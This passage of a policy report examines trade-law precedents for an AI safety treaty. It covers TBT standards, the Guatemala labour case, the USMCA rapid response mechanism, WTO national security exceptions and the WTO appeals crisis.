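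By August 2024, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, had published 31 AI standards and was working on 36 more, by da Fonseca Azevedo's count. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* makes a similar case for TBT, arguing that common standards help connected products work together and spare companies unnecessary differences between national rules.

The main objection is that TBT does not require a government with no AI rules to adopt any, however good the international standards are. Cihon's mechanism could bring national rules closer together only once governments have decided to regulate. Market pressure may persuade developers who sell abroad to follow the standards, but it would not affect a developer that sold only at home or kept its most capable model for its own use.

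A weak international standard could make stricter national rules harder to defend. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, adopted limits for hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and the United States then used them to challenge the European ban. If developers' representatives dominated the committee that wrote an AI testing standard, a country that wanted harder tests might have to explain why the standard was inadequate. It would have some room to do so, because the TBT Agreement lets governments depart from a standard that would not achieve their aim, and the hormones ruling allowed a similar freedom for food.

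An AI treaty could supply the missing duty by requiring every party to impose tests based on a recognised international standard. Under TBT, a rule that followed the standard would then be presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A party with stricter rules would lose that presumption, though a complainant would still have to prove its case. The parties could agree not to challenge stricter rules under older trade agreements, but a WTO member outside the AI treaty would not be bound by that promise and could still bring a complaint on behalf of its developers.

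## Labour standards: the Guatemala case and the Mexican factory mechanism

Labour chapters in trade agreements are a closer model for AI safety rules than TRIPS because they oblige governments to protect people rather than property. The United States has tried two ways to enforce them. Under its agreement with Central America, it spent six years on a case against Guatemala and lost, although the panel agreed that Guatemalan courts had failed 74 workers. Under USMCA, the agreement with Mexico and Canada, it can bring a complaint about a single Mexican factory, and workers have often won their jobs back within about a year.

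### Three conditions for a breach

The 2004 trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA-DR) says that governments will "strive to ensure" that their laws protect internationally recognised labour rights. The binding duty, in Article 16.2.1(a), is narrower, and a government breaches it only if three conditions hold:

1. The government fails to enforce its own labour laws effectively.
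2. The failure occurs "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction".
3. It occurs "in a manner affecting trade between the Parties".

The minimum standard is therefore whatever a country's own law requires. The article also gives governments a defence similar to the leeway over enforcement budgets in TRIPS. A government complies if its inaction reflects reasonable discretion or a good-faith decision about where to spend its resources. The panel in the Guatemala case put the burden of proving this defence on the accused government, because outsiders rarely know why a ministry spent its money as it did.

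### Nine years from complaint to ruling

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor. The United States asked for a panel in August 2011. This was the first labour case it had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement, according to *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*, by the labour rights group ILRF. The United States and Guatemala then put the case on hold to negotiate an enforcement plan, which they signed in April 2013. Guatemala did not carry out key parts of the plan, and the United States revived the case in September 2014. One of the three panellists resigned after the hearing, and the panel did not rule until June 2017.

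The main claim was about workers fired for trying to organise. Guatemalan law requires a judge to order their reinstatement within 24 hours of a complaint and to ensure that the employer obeys. The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) found that courts had left such orders unenforced at eight worksites, for between three and a half months and six years. The panel called the second condition, a sustained or recurring course of inaction, a "close question" because 74 workers over five years seemed a small number, but the courts had ignored very precise duties. It assumed that the condition was met, since the claim failed on the trade condition anyway.

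Guatemala argued that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade only if it changes prices or the volume of trade. The panel disagreed, because an employer might keep the savings as profit, a complainant could rarely separate the effect of cheap labour from that of exchange rates or material costs, and the panel had no power to make employers disclose their accounts. The United States argued that any unenforced labour law that lowered an exporter's costs affected trade. The panel thought this would leave the words "affecting trade" almost meaningless. It chose a test between the two, under which a failure affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the treaty's members. A complainant could prove this by inference, without exact figures.

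| Employer | What the United States proved | Did it affect trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies that load ships at the port of Quetzal | Courts did not enforce orders to reinstate groups of workers | Not proved: no evidence that exporters paid less for loading |
| Avandia, clothing | Seven of nine fired union organisers were still out of work there nine months later | Yes |
| Fribo, clothing | Fifteen workers waited three months to return, and seven never received back pay | Not proved: no evidence of how the delay affected the union |
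| Alianza, clothing | One worker did not get a job back, though the United States alleged 33 | Not proved: one dismissal was too little |
| Solesa, rubber | Two workers did not get their jobs back | Not proved: no adequate evidence that Solesa exported to treaty members |

Avandia had fired the entire provisional committee of a new union, and the panel inferred that this removed the risk of collective bargaining for some time. But a single case was not a recurring course of inaction. The eight failures together might have formed such a course, but the United States had not shown that it affected trade.

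A second claim, about labour inspections, also failed. The United States said that workers from 70 coffee farms had filed more than 80 complaints since 2006, and that some inspectors had demanded petrol money before they would visit. The panel found only one proven failure, when inspectors did nothing after Fribo obstructed them in 2007. Many of the other allegations concerned events after the United States requested a panel in August 2011, so they could not establish a breach. UN and International Labour Organization (ILO) reports described failings across the country, but the United States cited them only to rebut Guatemala's arguments, not as a basis for its claims.

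### Was the trade test too narrow?

In ILRF's *Labor Experts Censure “Wrong Turn” in CAFTA Arbitration Decision*, labour lawyers Eric Gottwald, Jeff Vogt and Lance Compa call the panel's analysis "divorced from labor law reality". They point out that two of the three panellists were trade lawyers with no labour expertise. *Trade and labour linkages and the US–Guatemala panel report* (2021) describes the panel's reading of the trade condition as relatively narrow.

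The panel rejected the much narrower test Guatemala wanted, and it explained what evidence would have helped. As in the piracy case against China, the United States left out facts it could probably have gathered. A union organiser could have described how the dismissals affected other workers, and a rough estimate of loading charges as a share of exporters' costs might have supported the port claims. The United States also tried to file more than 2,700 pages of evidence after the hearing, but the panel refused it as too late.

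The critics' case against the treaty is more persuasive than their case against the panel. Even a well-prepared complainant would have had to show that firing union leaders gave someone a trade advantage, which has little to do with whether the workers deserved protection. An AI treaty with the same condition might sometimes be easier to enforce, because skipping safety tests saves a developer time and money. But it would probably not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally, and a complainant might lose a case over a serious failure that would have cost very little to prevent.

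### What USMCA changed

Article 23.5 of USMCA, as published by Global Affairs Canada, still requires a sustained or recurring failure that affects trade or investment. But the drafters fixed several of the weaknesses that had helped Guatemala:

- Each country must adopt and maintain the rights in the ILO's 1998 declaration, which include the right to organise, as well as acceptable rules on minimum wages, hours and safety. A country can no longer comply just by enforcing weak laws.
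- According to Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a panel must presume that a failure to enforce affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise.
- A government's decisions about enforcement resources no longer excuse a failure.

Some members of Congress doubted that disputes between governments would be enough, even with these changes. The negotiators therefore added a separate procedure between the United States and Mexico, the rapid response mechanism, for complaints that a particular workplace is denying workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. A case against a Mexican factory runs as follows:

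1. Anyone may petition a US government committee, which has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence.
2. The United States asks Mexico to review the factory. It may also suspend "liquidation", the final calculation of customs duties on the factory's goods, which leaves importers unsure what they will owe.
3. Mexico has 10 days to agree to a review and 45 days from the request to complete it.
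4. If Mexico finds a denial of rights, the two governments have 10 days to try to agree on a remedy.
5. If they cannot agree, the United States may request a panel of labour experts, which can carry out a verification at the factory.
6. If the panel finds a denial of rights, the United States may withdraw tariff benefits from the factory's goods or impose penalties on them. It may block imports from repeat offenders.

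The complainant does not have to show a pattern of failures or an effect on trade. The factory only has to be in a covered sector, such as manufacturing or mining, and either sell across the border or compete with imports. The Guatemala panel had refused to read CAFTA-DR as allowing complaints without such proof, but said the treaty's drafters could have used clearer words if they had wanted that rule.

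### How many cases, and how fast

The United States brought two cases in 2021, four in 2022, twelve in 2023 and thirteen in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) counts 42 in all. The United States filed three more between 25 September and 13 October 2026, all against car industry suppliers, so the total is probably in the mid-forties.

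The steps from petition to agreed remedy are meant to take about 85 days, but real cases take longer. Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, gives the petition dates for four factories where the governments agreed remedies in February 2026, about six to sixteen months after the petitions. At Yazaki, a maker of car components, a union petitioned in October 2025 and the United States closed the case just under ten months later, in August 2026.

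ICPA's *Labor* (2026) describes a case at Corporación de Occidente, a tyre manufacturer in the state of Jalisco. Two dismissed workers petitioned on 28 October 2025, and the United States requested a review on 26 November. On 23 January 2026, about two weeks after the 45-day deadline, Mexico concluded that the company had not denied anyone's rights. The United States could have asked for a panel if it disagreed, but the governments negotiated instead. On 2 October they announced a plan that gave the workers a remedy without any official finding that the company had broken the rules. Twelve dismissed workers would get their jobs back with full back pay, or receive severance. The company also had to train all staff on neutrality towards unions and set up an anonymous complaints system, and Mexico would monitor compliance.

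The best-known success came at the General Motors plant in Silao, which had 6,500 employees. The United States requested a review there in May 2021, and WITA (2023) lists it as the first case to conclude. The case led to a democratic vote on the existing union contract. Workers then formed an independent union, which negotiated an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

Results across all the cases are more mixed. Brookings reports that 32 cases had ended by August 2025, and that workers gained a new union or a new or revised collective agreement in 11 of them. VU Manufacturing, already close to bankruptcy, shut its factory instead of bargaining with an independent union. The US government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, through back pay, reinstatement or fair union elections. That is less than 1 per cent of Mexico's manufacturing workforce of more than five million.

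Some factories may have improved conditions to avoid a complaint, but Brookings finds no sign of this in wages across the economy. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins*, Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers union says the mechanism has had some local impact and probably a demonstration effect, but "it has not actually changed the reality".

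### Mexico's own reform

For most of the past century, Mexico's state and employers controlled most unions, which signed contracts meant to keep workers quiet. Unions complained to the ILO about this in 2009, and the US government pressed for change during talks on a Pacific trade agreement in 2015 and 2016. Mexico reformed its constitution and in 2019 passed a law that gave workers secret votes on their unions and contracts. It also created new labour courts and an independent body to register unions.

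The effects of the mechanism and the reform are hard to separate. The reform had introduced votes on existing contracts, and many early cases, including the one at Silao, were about these votes, so the United States was helping to enforce a law that Mexico had only just adopted. USMCA committed Mexico to much of the reform, which a new Mexican government also wanted. At a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, workers organised an independent union without using the mechanism. Their success might be due to the new law, to management's fear of a complaint, or to both.

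Funding also helped. The US Congress set aside $180 million over four years to support Mexico's reforms and $30 million over eight years to monitor compliance. Both governments have since cut some of their funding for this work. A similar mechanism might achieve much less in a country with no working labour courts.

### A mechanism for one country's factories

The mechanism applies almost entirely to Mexico. The United States can complain about any covered Mexican workplace, but Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if that workplace is already subject to an enforced order of the US labour relations board. Mexico has never made such a complaint. Canada has a similar arrangement with Mexico, but none with the United States.

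Neutral panels have also played a small part. The Congressional Research Service counts six cases that involved a panel, and ICPA lists three decisions. In the first, about the San Martín mine in 2024, the panel found it had no jurisdiction. The United States won the other two, against the call-centre company Atento in August 2025 and the Camino Rojo mine in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor's *US gets 2nd win in front of US-Mexico-Canada Agreement panel* describes these two wins as the only successful labour cases under any trade agreement's dispute system.

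Most cases therefore depend on bargaining between governments, and the United States can put pressure on a factory before anyone neutral has looked at the evidence. It suspended liquidation for Carolina Performance Fabrics, a textile maker, on the same day it requested a review. This might be unfair to an innocent company, but it gives a guilty one a reason to settle quickly. Brookings reports that Mexico increasingly demands more evidence and wants the mechanism to be a last resort. Unions credit the mechanism with dozens of victories but criticise flawed investigations and slow panels (Trade Justice Network, *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections*, 2026).

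The joint review of July 2026, at which the United States declined to extend USMCA, left the labour rules unchanged. The US trade representative told the Senate that labour would probably need more work in 2027. Unions want the mechanism to cover farms and to apply fully to American and Canadian workplaces. In July 2026 the United States also acted outside the agreement, using Section 301 to impose a 10 per cent tariff on Canada and Mexico after deciding unilaterally that they had failed to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. Both governments dispute the finding.

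### What could carry over to AI developers

A treaty that covered a handful of AI developers could borrow several features. It could identify the developers by a computing threshold, so that complainants would not have to prove an effect on trade. They could act on one missed safety test without waiting for a pattern. The treaty could also let employees and outside researchers petition a government, set deadlines of weeks, and refer disputes to technical experts. Penalties would fall on the developer, not on unrelated exporters as in the beef dispute.

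Other features would need to change. Customs officers can hold up car parts, but a model that customers reach over the internet never passes through customs, so the complaining country might have to suspend the developer's sales there instead. That would not hurt a developer with few customers in that country. The remedies also work better for labour, because a company can rehire a worker and pay the lost wages, but nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. Fired workers also know what happened to them, while the public may never hear that a developer skipped a test. Petitions would therefore depend on protection for employees who report skipped tests, and on inspectors' access to the developer.

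The source of the pressure would be the hardest feature to copy in an AI treaty. Mexican factories settle because they need American buyers, and the United States accepted the mechanism while largely exempting its own workplaces. Several leading AI developers are American, so a treaty with the same imbalance would leave out some of the most important companies to cover.

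## Saudi Arabia's piracy case and the national security exception

A government accused of breaking a trade agreement can argue that it acted to protect its essential security interests. Governments rarely used this defence until Russia raised it in a case that Ukraine began in 2016. Saudi Arabia then used it in a case about pirated football broadcasts, and the United States used it to defend tariffs on steel and aluminium. Russia won, Saudi Arabia won in part, and the United States lost but denied that a panel could decide the matter. An AI treaty would probably need a similar clause, because governments already treat advanced chips and models as security matters.

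### Who decides what security requires?

Article 73 of TRIPS, as published by the WTO, has three parts. Nothing in the agreement:

- requires a member to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests;
- prevents a member from taking "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations";
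- prevents a member from carrying out its duties under the United Nations Charter to keep the peace.

Article XXI of GATT, the agreement on goods, has almost the same wording. If the words "which it considers" govern the whole sentence, an emergency exists whenever a government says so, and a panel has nothing to decide. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging.

For decades nobody settled whether the national security exception is self-judging, meaning that each government decides for itself when it applies. Howse (2026), in *The World Trade Organization After Trump*, recalls that Sweden restricted imports of shoes and boots in 1975 to keep domestic factories in case of war. No government took the matter to a panel, and Sweden later dropped the restrictions. In 1985 Nicaragua challenged an American trade embargo. The rules then allowed the United States to block a panel, so it could keep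 the security claim out of the panel's remit. Every American administration since has held that the clause is self-judging.

### The test from the Russian case

From January 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the Russia–Ukraine border. They had to go through Belarus instead, and Russia banned some goods from transit altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia did not defend the restrictions in detail, but argued that the panel lost its jurisdiction as soon as Russia invoked national security. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could make no findings.

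The panel rejected this argument in its 2019 report, which *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints in part. Article XXI lists the circumstances in which a government may act, and the list would be pointless if each government could decide for itself whether those circumstances existed. The panel found support in the records of the 1947 negotiations, where an American delegate had explained that an exception for any measure relating to a country's security "would permit anything under the sun".

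A later panel, in the WTO's *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), set out the test in four steps:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? The panel decides this on the facts. An emergency can include armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a country, but an ordinary political or economic quarrel does not qualify.
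2. Did the government act during the emergency? The panel decides this too.
3. Has the government said which essential security interests it was protecting? It may choose them, but in good faith, and it cannot simply relabel a trade interest. It must explain more when the emergency is further from war.
4. Is there a plausible link between the action and those interests? The defence fails if the two are so remote that nobody could believe the government acted for that reason.

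If the action passes, the government alone decides whether it was necessary. The panel does not ask whether something less harmful would have worked as well, which is a central question when an exporter challenges a product rule under the TBT Agreement.

Russia passed, although it had explained very little. It described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, because it said it could not disclose some information. The panel thought this was barely sufficient, and accepted it because the United Nations had already recognised an armed conflict. The American delegation complained that the panel had argued Russia's case for it. The complaint has some merit, since a government that invokes security during a well-known war apparently needs to do little else.

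### A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Qatar denied the charge. The Qatari company beIN held the Middle Eastern rights to much of the world's most valuable sport, including the Premier League, according to Egypt Independent. That August a broadcaster calling itself beoutQ began copying beIN's channels and showing them as its own.

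Qatar filed a WTO complaint in October 2018. Saudi Arabia refused consultations and any other dealings with Qatar, so the two sides exchanged documents through WTO staff. The panel found two breaches of TRIPS. Saudi measures against showing sympathy for Qatar had stopped beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, which denied it access to the civil courts. Saudi Arabia had also failed to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ, as Article 61 requires for commercial-scale piracy.

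The United States had lost its main claim against China under the same article for lack of evidence. Qatar's task was easier because its complaint concerned a single pirate whose broadcasts anyone could watch. FIFA, UEFA, the Premier League and BBC Studios had also written to the Saudi authorities or to the satellite operator Arabsat, and a security firm had traced the broadcasts to Arabsat's satellites. An AI complainant might benefit similarly if several companies or laboratories had independently reported the same dangerous model.

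Saudi Arabia's security defence then went through the four steps:

| Step | Keeping beIN from Saudi lawyers | Not prosecuting beoutQ |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Yes: Saudi Arabia and several other states had broken off relations with Qatar | Yes, the same crisis |
| Timing | During the crisis | During the crisis, since beoutQ started in August 2017 |
| Stated interest | Protection from terrorism and extremism | The same |
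| Plausible link | Yes: part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris | No: prosecution required no contact with Qataris |

Qatar and Japan objected that Saudi Arabia's reasoning was circular, because it used its own decision to cut ties as proof of the emergency that justified cutting them. The panel avoided the issue by noting that Qatar was not challenging the break in relations. It also took no position on whether the accusations of terrorism were true. Qatar called Saudi Arabia's stated security interest too vague, but the panel replied that the requirement to state one is not particularly demanding.

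The fourth step decided the case. Saudi media had announced the measures against sympathy for Qatar on 6 June 2017, the day after the break, and a government that bars all Qataris from its territory might plausibly keep them out of its courts too. The failure to prosecute beoutQ had no such connection to the break. Saudi prosecutors could have used evidence from European football bodies, which beoutQ was also harming, without speaking to anyone in Qatar. Brazil, a third party, could not see how a country would protect its security by letting a pirate operate beyond its borders.

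The ruling is the best evidence that a security exception can have limits even during a real crisis. The panel examined each action separately, although the United Arab Emirates had urged it to treat them all as one response. But the panel upheld the lawyers' ban because it belonged to a very broad policy, so a government might do better by breaking off all cooperation than by making one targeted exception.

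### How the case ended

Both sides initially welcomed the report. According to Qatar's *Statement by the Ministry of Commerce and Industry*, Saudi Arabia said it had been "fully vindicated". Saudi Arabia nevertheless appealed on 28 July 2020, when the WTO's appeals court had too few members to hear cases. The ruling therefore never became binding.

In January 2021 Saudi Arabia and Qatar restored relations at a summit in the Saudi town of Al-Ula. Middle East Monitor reported that Saudi Arabia lifted its ban on beIN that October, three years after Qatar's complaint. In January 2022 Saudi Arabia withdrew its appeal, and Qatar suspended its request for WTO members to adopt the report. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* records that Qatar formally ended the dispute in April 2022.

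The panel's ruling may still have had some effect. World IP Review reported that in August 2020, two months after the ruling and during the appeal, Saudi Arabia's intellectual property office and its television regulator agreed to enforce rights jointly. But the agreement does not show that anyone was prosecuted, and beIN returned to the Saudi market more because of the political settlement than because of the ruling.

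### American steel tariffs

In 2018 the first Trump administration used Section 232 of a 1962 law to put tariffs on steel and aluminium imports. Section 232 lets the president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds harmful to national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO, and the same three panellists heard all four cases (Raja, 2022, *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*).

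The United States argued that the world was producing far too much steel and aluminium, which threatened the industries its defence relied on. The panellists ruled in December 2022 that this was not an emergency in international relations. Howse quotes their finding that the situation lacked the necessary "gravity or severity of tensions on the international plane". The United States therefore could not rely on the national security exception, and the panellists did not have to decide whether steel and aluminium production matters to defence.

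The US government said that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" a member's response to security threats (USTR, 2022). It kept the tariffs and announced an appeal in January 2023, although no one was available to hear it. This put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*. The United States also said it would ask WTO members to agree on an authoritative interpretation of the exception.

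According to Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the Biden administration had meanwhile used the tariffs to obtain import quotas from the European Union and others, which suggests commercial motives were present too. American officials did welcome another panel's finding, in August 2023, that China had retaliated illegally against the same tariffs. USTR (2023) said it was pleased that the panel had recognised them as security measures.

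### AI chips and models as security matters

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. GATT generally prohibits export bans, so such controls need an exception. The United States could argue that the chips supply China's armed forces "directly or indirectly", the wording of the clause on military goods. A panel would probably accept this for chips sold to a military laboratory. It might be less willing to accept it for chips sold to a video game company, because the panel in the Russia case noted that "relating to" requires a close and genuine connection. The United States could also argue that its relations with China amount to an emergency, in which case the controls would need only a plausible link to that emergency.

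Governments have begun to control models as well. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

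Withdrawing a model would not breach a minimum AI safety standard, since a party may always be stricter than the minimum. A foreign government whose companies lost access might complain under a trade agreement, and the United States would presumably answer that it alone decides what its security requires. The more serious problem for a safety treaty is that a government that can withdraw a model for security reasons can also decide that security requires releasing a model early, testing it less or keeping it secret.

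Whether a treaty would allow this depends heavily on the wording of its exception. The texts that Weiler and colleagues collect differ a good deal. Suppose that a government excused a developer from safety tests because its model was urgently needed to defend power stations against hackers:

| Agreement | What the security exception covers | Would it excuse the missing tests? |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPS and GATT | Nuclear materials, military supplies, war or international emergency | Only if the attacks were part of such an emergency, or the model supplied the armed forces |
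| CETA (Canada and the EU) | Similar, but includes services and technology for a military "or other security establishment" | Possibly, if a security agency used the model |
| RCEP (China and 14 other Asia-Pacific countries) | Adds national emergencies and the protection of critical public infrastructure | Probably |
| USMCA | Whatever a party considers necessary to protect its essential security interests | Almost certainly |

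Even the TRIPS wording could leave a large gap in AI safety rules. If a panel accepted that rivalry between two AI powers was an emergency, a government could plausibly claim that every month spent on testing helped its rival. The panel could not then ask whether a shorter test would have been enough. The government would have a weaker claim that security required it to exempt an ordinary consumer chatbot from testing, much like Saudi Arabia's claim about beoutQ. But the same model often serves consumers and soldiers, so the two uses may be hard to separate.

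Article 73's provision on information could do even more damage. It isn't limited to listed circumstances, so a government may withhold whatever it considers sensitive, in peace or war. Test results and incident reports for the most capable models would often qualify, especially if they revealed how to carry out a cyberattack. Other parties might then suspect a breach but be unable to prove it.

### A narrow exception or a broad one?

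The argument for a narrow exception is that a broad one would exempt the developers of the most capable models, because governments are most likely to call those companies strategic. Those are the models an AI safety floor is for. Abbott makes the general point about the WTO that its rules are not particularly relevant if a government can escape them just by mentioning security.

Defenders of a broad exception reply that governments have usually been restrained in using it. The Russian panel observed that most earlier uses of the clause on emergencies had involved armed conflict or acute crises, not disguised protectionism. Fear of imitation can also hold governments back. In Abbott's example, if the United States cancelled Chinese companies' patents on security grounds, China could do the same to American companies, and American industry would probably lose more. But that deterrent would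 work badly for AI safety, because if one country excused its developers from tests, its rivals might respond by excusing theirs, and everyone would be less safe.

A stronger argument for a broad exception is that some governments would refuse to sign without one. Howse thinks no American administration would have let a panel decide when an economic problem becomes a security threat, and that a working appeals court would have caused a major crisis by upholding the steel rulings. The United States has since written its view into new agreements. Abbott describes its 2025 trade deal with Malaysia, which leaves each side free to impose tariffs to protect its "economic or national security". Panels also have limited expertise, and the Saudi panel admitted it was not well placed to judge which security interests are essential.

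Some major powers have accepted outside review of national security claims. The EU and Japan supported it in the Saudi case, and so did Russia, which had argued the opposite when it was the defendant. China accepted it in the Russian case, while urging extreme caution. The United States seems the most likely to refuse, and an AI treaty could hardly do without it. Governments that accept review of a transit ban might also still object to outsiders examining a model their armed forces use. The first AI treaty, negotiated at the Council of Europe, leaves national security activities largely to each party.

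Drafters might get further by limiting what a government can do with the exception than by asking a panel to judge its security concerns. They could exclude systems built only for military use but keep any model offered to the public under the ordinary testing rules. They could also borrow a duty from the WTO's agreement on services, absent from TRIPS, that requires members to report security measures "to the fullest extent possible" and to say when they end. For secret test results, the treaty could let a few cleared inspectors confirm that a test took place without publishing what it found. A government determined to hide a model could still do so, but it would have to conceal its use of the exemption as well, rather than just declare that security was at stake.

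## China's patent injunctions and the loss of the WTO appeals court

The rulings against Saudi Arabia over piracy and the United States over steel never took effect, because both governments appealed to a court that could no longer hear cases. Any WTO member that loses can now do the same, whatever its defence. Some members have agreed on a substitute for the court, and in July 2025 its arbitrators ruled on Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. They had to decide whether a country that meets a minimum standard at home must also avoid obstructing other countries' rules. An AI treaty would raise the same question, since developers sell their models across borders.

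### An appeals court without judges

WTO governments appoint the Appellate Body's members by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment. The United States has done so since 2017, under presidents of both parties. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left too few to hear an appeal.

METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists five American complaints about the Appellate Body: it missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave unnecessary opinions, reviewed the meaning of national laws and treated its own reports as precedent. The complaint about national laws is awkward for the United States, which won the mailbox case against India partly because the judges were willing to examine Indian patent law.

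Other governments keep trying to fill the Appellate Body's seats. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd such proposal on 24 November 2026. The United States refused again, saying that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations and that the United States had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

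The law firm Freshfields explains that, without a working appeals court, a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it. Under Article 16.4 of the WTO's dispute rules, members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete. An appeal that nobody can hear is never complete, so the report never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

An online encyclopedia article, *Appellate Body*, put the number of blocked rulings at 32 in April 2025, and there has been at least one more since. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that American tax credits for products with domestic content broke three WTO agreements (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The United States appealed, while also blocking the appointment of appeals judges for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

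The total is only a rough guide to the damage. Some of these disputes were settled, as Qatar's with Saudi Arabia was, but a government can also gain from threatening an appeal it never files. A panel reported in July 2026 on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars, and the two governments have repeatedly asked the other members to postpone adopting the report while they negotiate, each knowing that the other could still block it.

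### The substitute that some members accept

Article 25 of the dispute rules lets two governments send a disagreement to arbitration. In April 2020 nineteen members promised to use it for appeals among themselves, in the WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020), usually called the MPIA. The Chinese patent case shows how it works:

1. The two governments confirmed in July 2023, long before they knew who would win, that they would arbitrate any appeal.
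2. The panel gave its report to them in February 2025. The EU had lost on most points, and at the end of March it asked the panel to suspend its work before the report went to the other members.
3. The EU appealed on 22 April, and China filed an appeal of its own six days later.
4. Three arbitrators, drawn from a standing pool of ten, heard the case in June and issued a binding award on 21 July, exactly 90 days after the EU's appeal.

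By March 2026 the arrangement had 34 participants, including China, Japan, Britain, Canada and the EU, which counts as one. They issued a joint statement, *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (WTO, 2026). The United States and India have not joined. According to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, the United States objects that the MPIA repeats the old court's overreach, and India objects that a club of willing members undermines decision by consensus. So of the two countries with the most important AI developers, only China has accepted binding appeals.

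Participants have seldom used the MPIA. In *中国の禁訴令に関するパネル報告及び仲裁判断*, the Japanese lawyer Miyaoka (2025) counts the Chinese case as the third appeal decided under Article 25 and the second under the MPIA. But a promise to arbitrate may be useful even when nobody appeals. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* describes two disputes, over European steel safeguards and avocados in Costa Rica, in which governments had agreed to arbitrate and then did not appeal.

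An AI treaty could avoid the problem by making the first ruling final, an idea that WTO members discussed in October 2026, but then nobody could correct a mistake. In the Chinese case, the arbitrators overturned the panel on the most important point.

### Orders not to sue abroad

A phone that connects to a mobile network has to use technology that many companies have patented. A patent is "standard-essential" if no product can meet a technical standard without using it. Its owner typically promises the organisation that wrote the standard to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise does not set a price, and if the owner and a phone maker disagree on one, the owner can sue for infringement in each country where it holds a patent. The phone maker may prefer to ask a single court to set the terms of a worldwide licence.

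In 2020 Chinese courts began to protect their own licensing cases with anti-suit injunctions, orders that forbid a party to start or continue a case elsewhere. Samsung, for example, asked a court in Wuhan to set the terms for its use of Ericsson's patents, while Ericsson sued in Texas and other places. JD Supra's *EU v China* reports that on 25 December 2020 the Wuhan court ordered Ericsson not to seek injunctions over those patents or ask any other court to set royalties, inside or outside China. Ericsson also could not ask a foreign court to make Samsung withdraw its request. The fine for disobeying was 1 million yuan a day, about $150,000.

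On 18 February 2022, the EU complained to the WTO about five such orders, four of which had helped Chinese phone makers, and about the policy behind them. China had never written the policy down, so the EU's evidence for it was the orders, a report in which the Supreme People's Court described building an anti-suit injunction system "with Chinese characteristics", and an endorsement from a committee of China's legislature.

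China replied that these were only separate court decisions applying ordinary procedural law. The panel found a general policy that was likely to continue, and the arbitrators agreed. The EU was able to prove a practice largely because Chinese officials had praised it in public. The United States had failed to prove one in the piracy case.

### What "give effect" requires

| Issue | Panel | Arbitrators |
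|---|---|---|
| Did China have an unwritten policy? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it violate patent owners' right to stop others from using their inventions? | No | Yes |
| Did it violate their right to conclude licences? | No | Yes |
| Did it violate the rule that courts must be able to order infringers to stop? | No | No |
| Did China have to publish an important order in a case between Xiaomi and InterDigital? | Yes | Yes |

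The panel decided the main issue by asking what China owed patent owners within China. Patents are national rights, and the EU did not claim that Chinese patents gave their owners too little protection. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *WTO rules in favour of China in EU patent enforcement complaint* (2025) explains that the panel found nothing in TRIPS that expressly prohibits measures limiting patent enforcement in other countries.

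The arbitrators took a broader view of the opening sentence of Article 1.1, which requires members to "give effect" to the agreement. The WTO award gives three main reasons:

- The next two sentences of the article use the word "implement", which can mean passing a law once. To give effect to an agreement means keeping it working all the time.
- TRIPS depends on every member having a national system of protection. Those systems cannot function if members may frustrate the rights that others grant in their own territory.
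- Article 7 of TRIPS calls for a balance of rights and obligations, which one member would upset by stopping people from using their rights in another.

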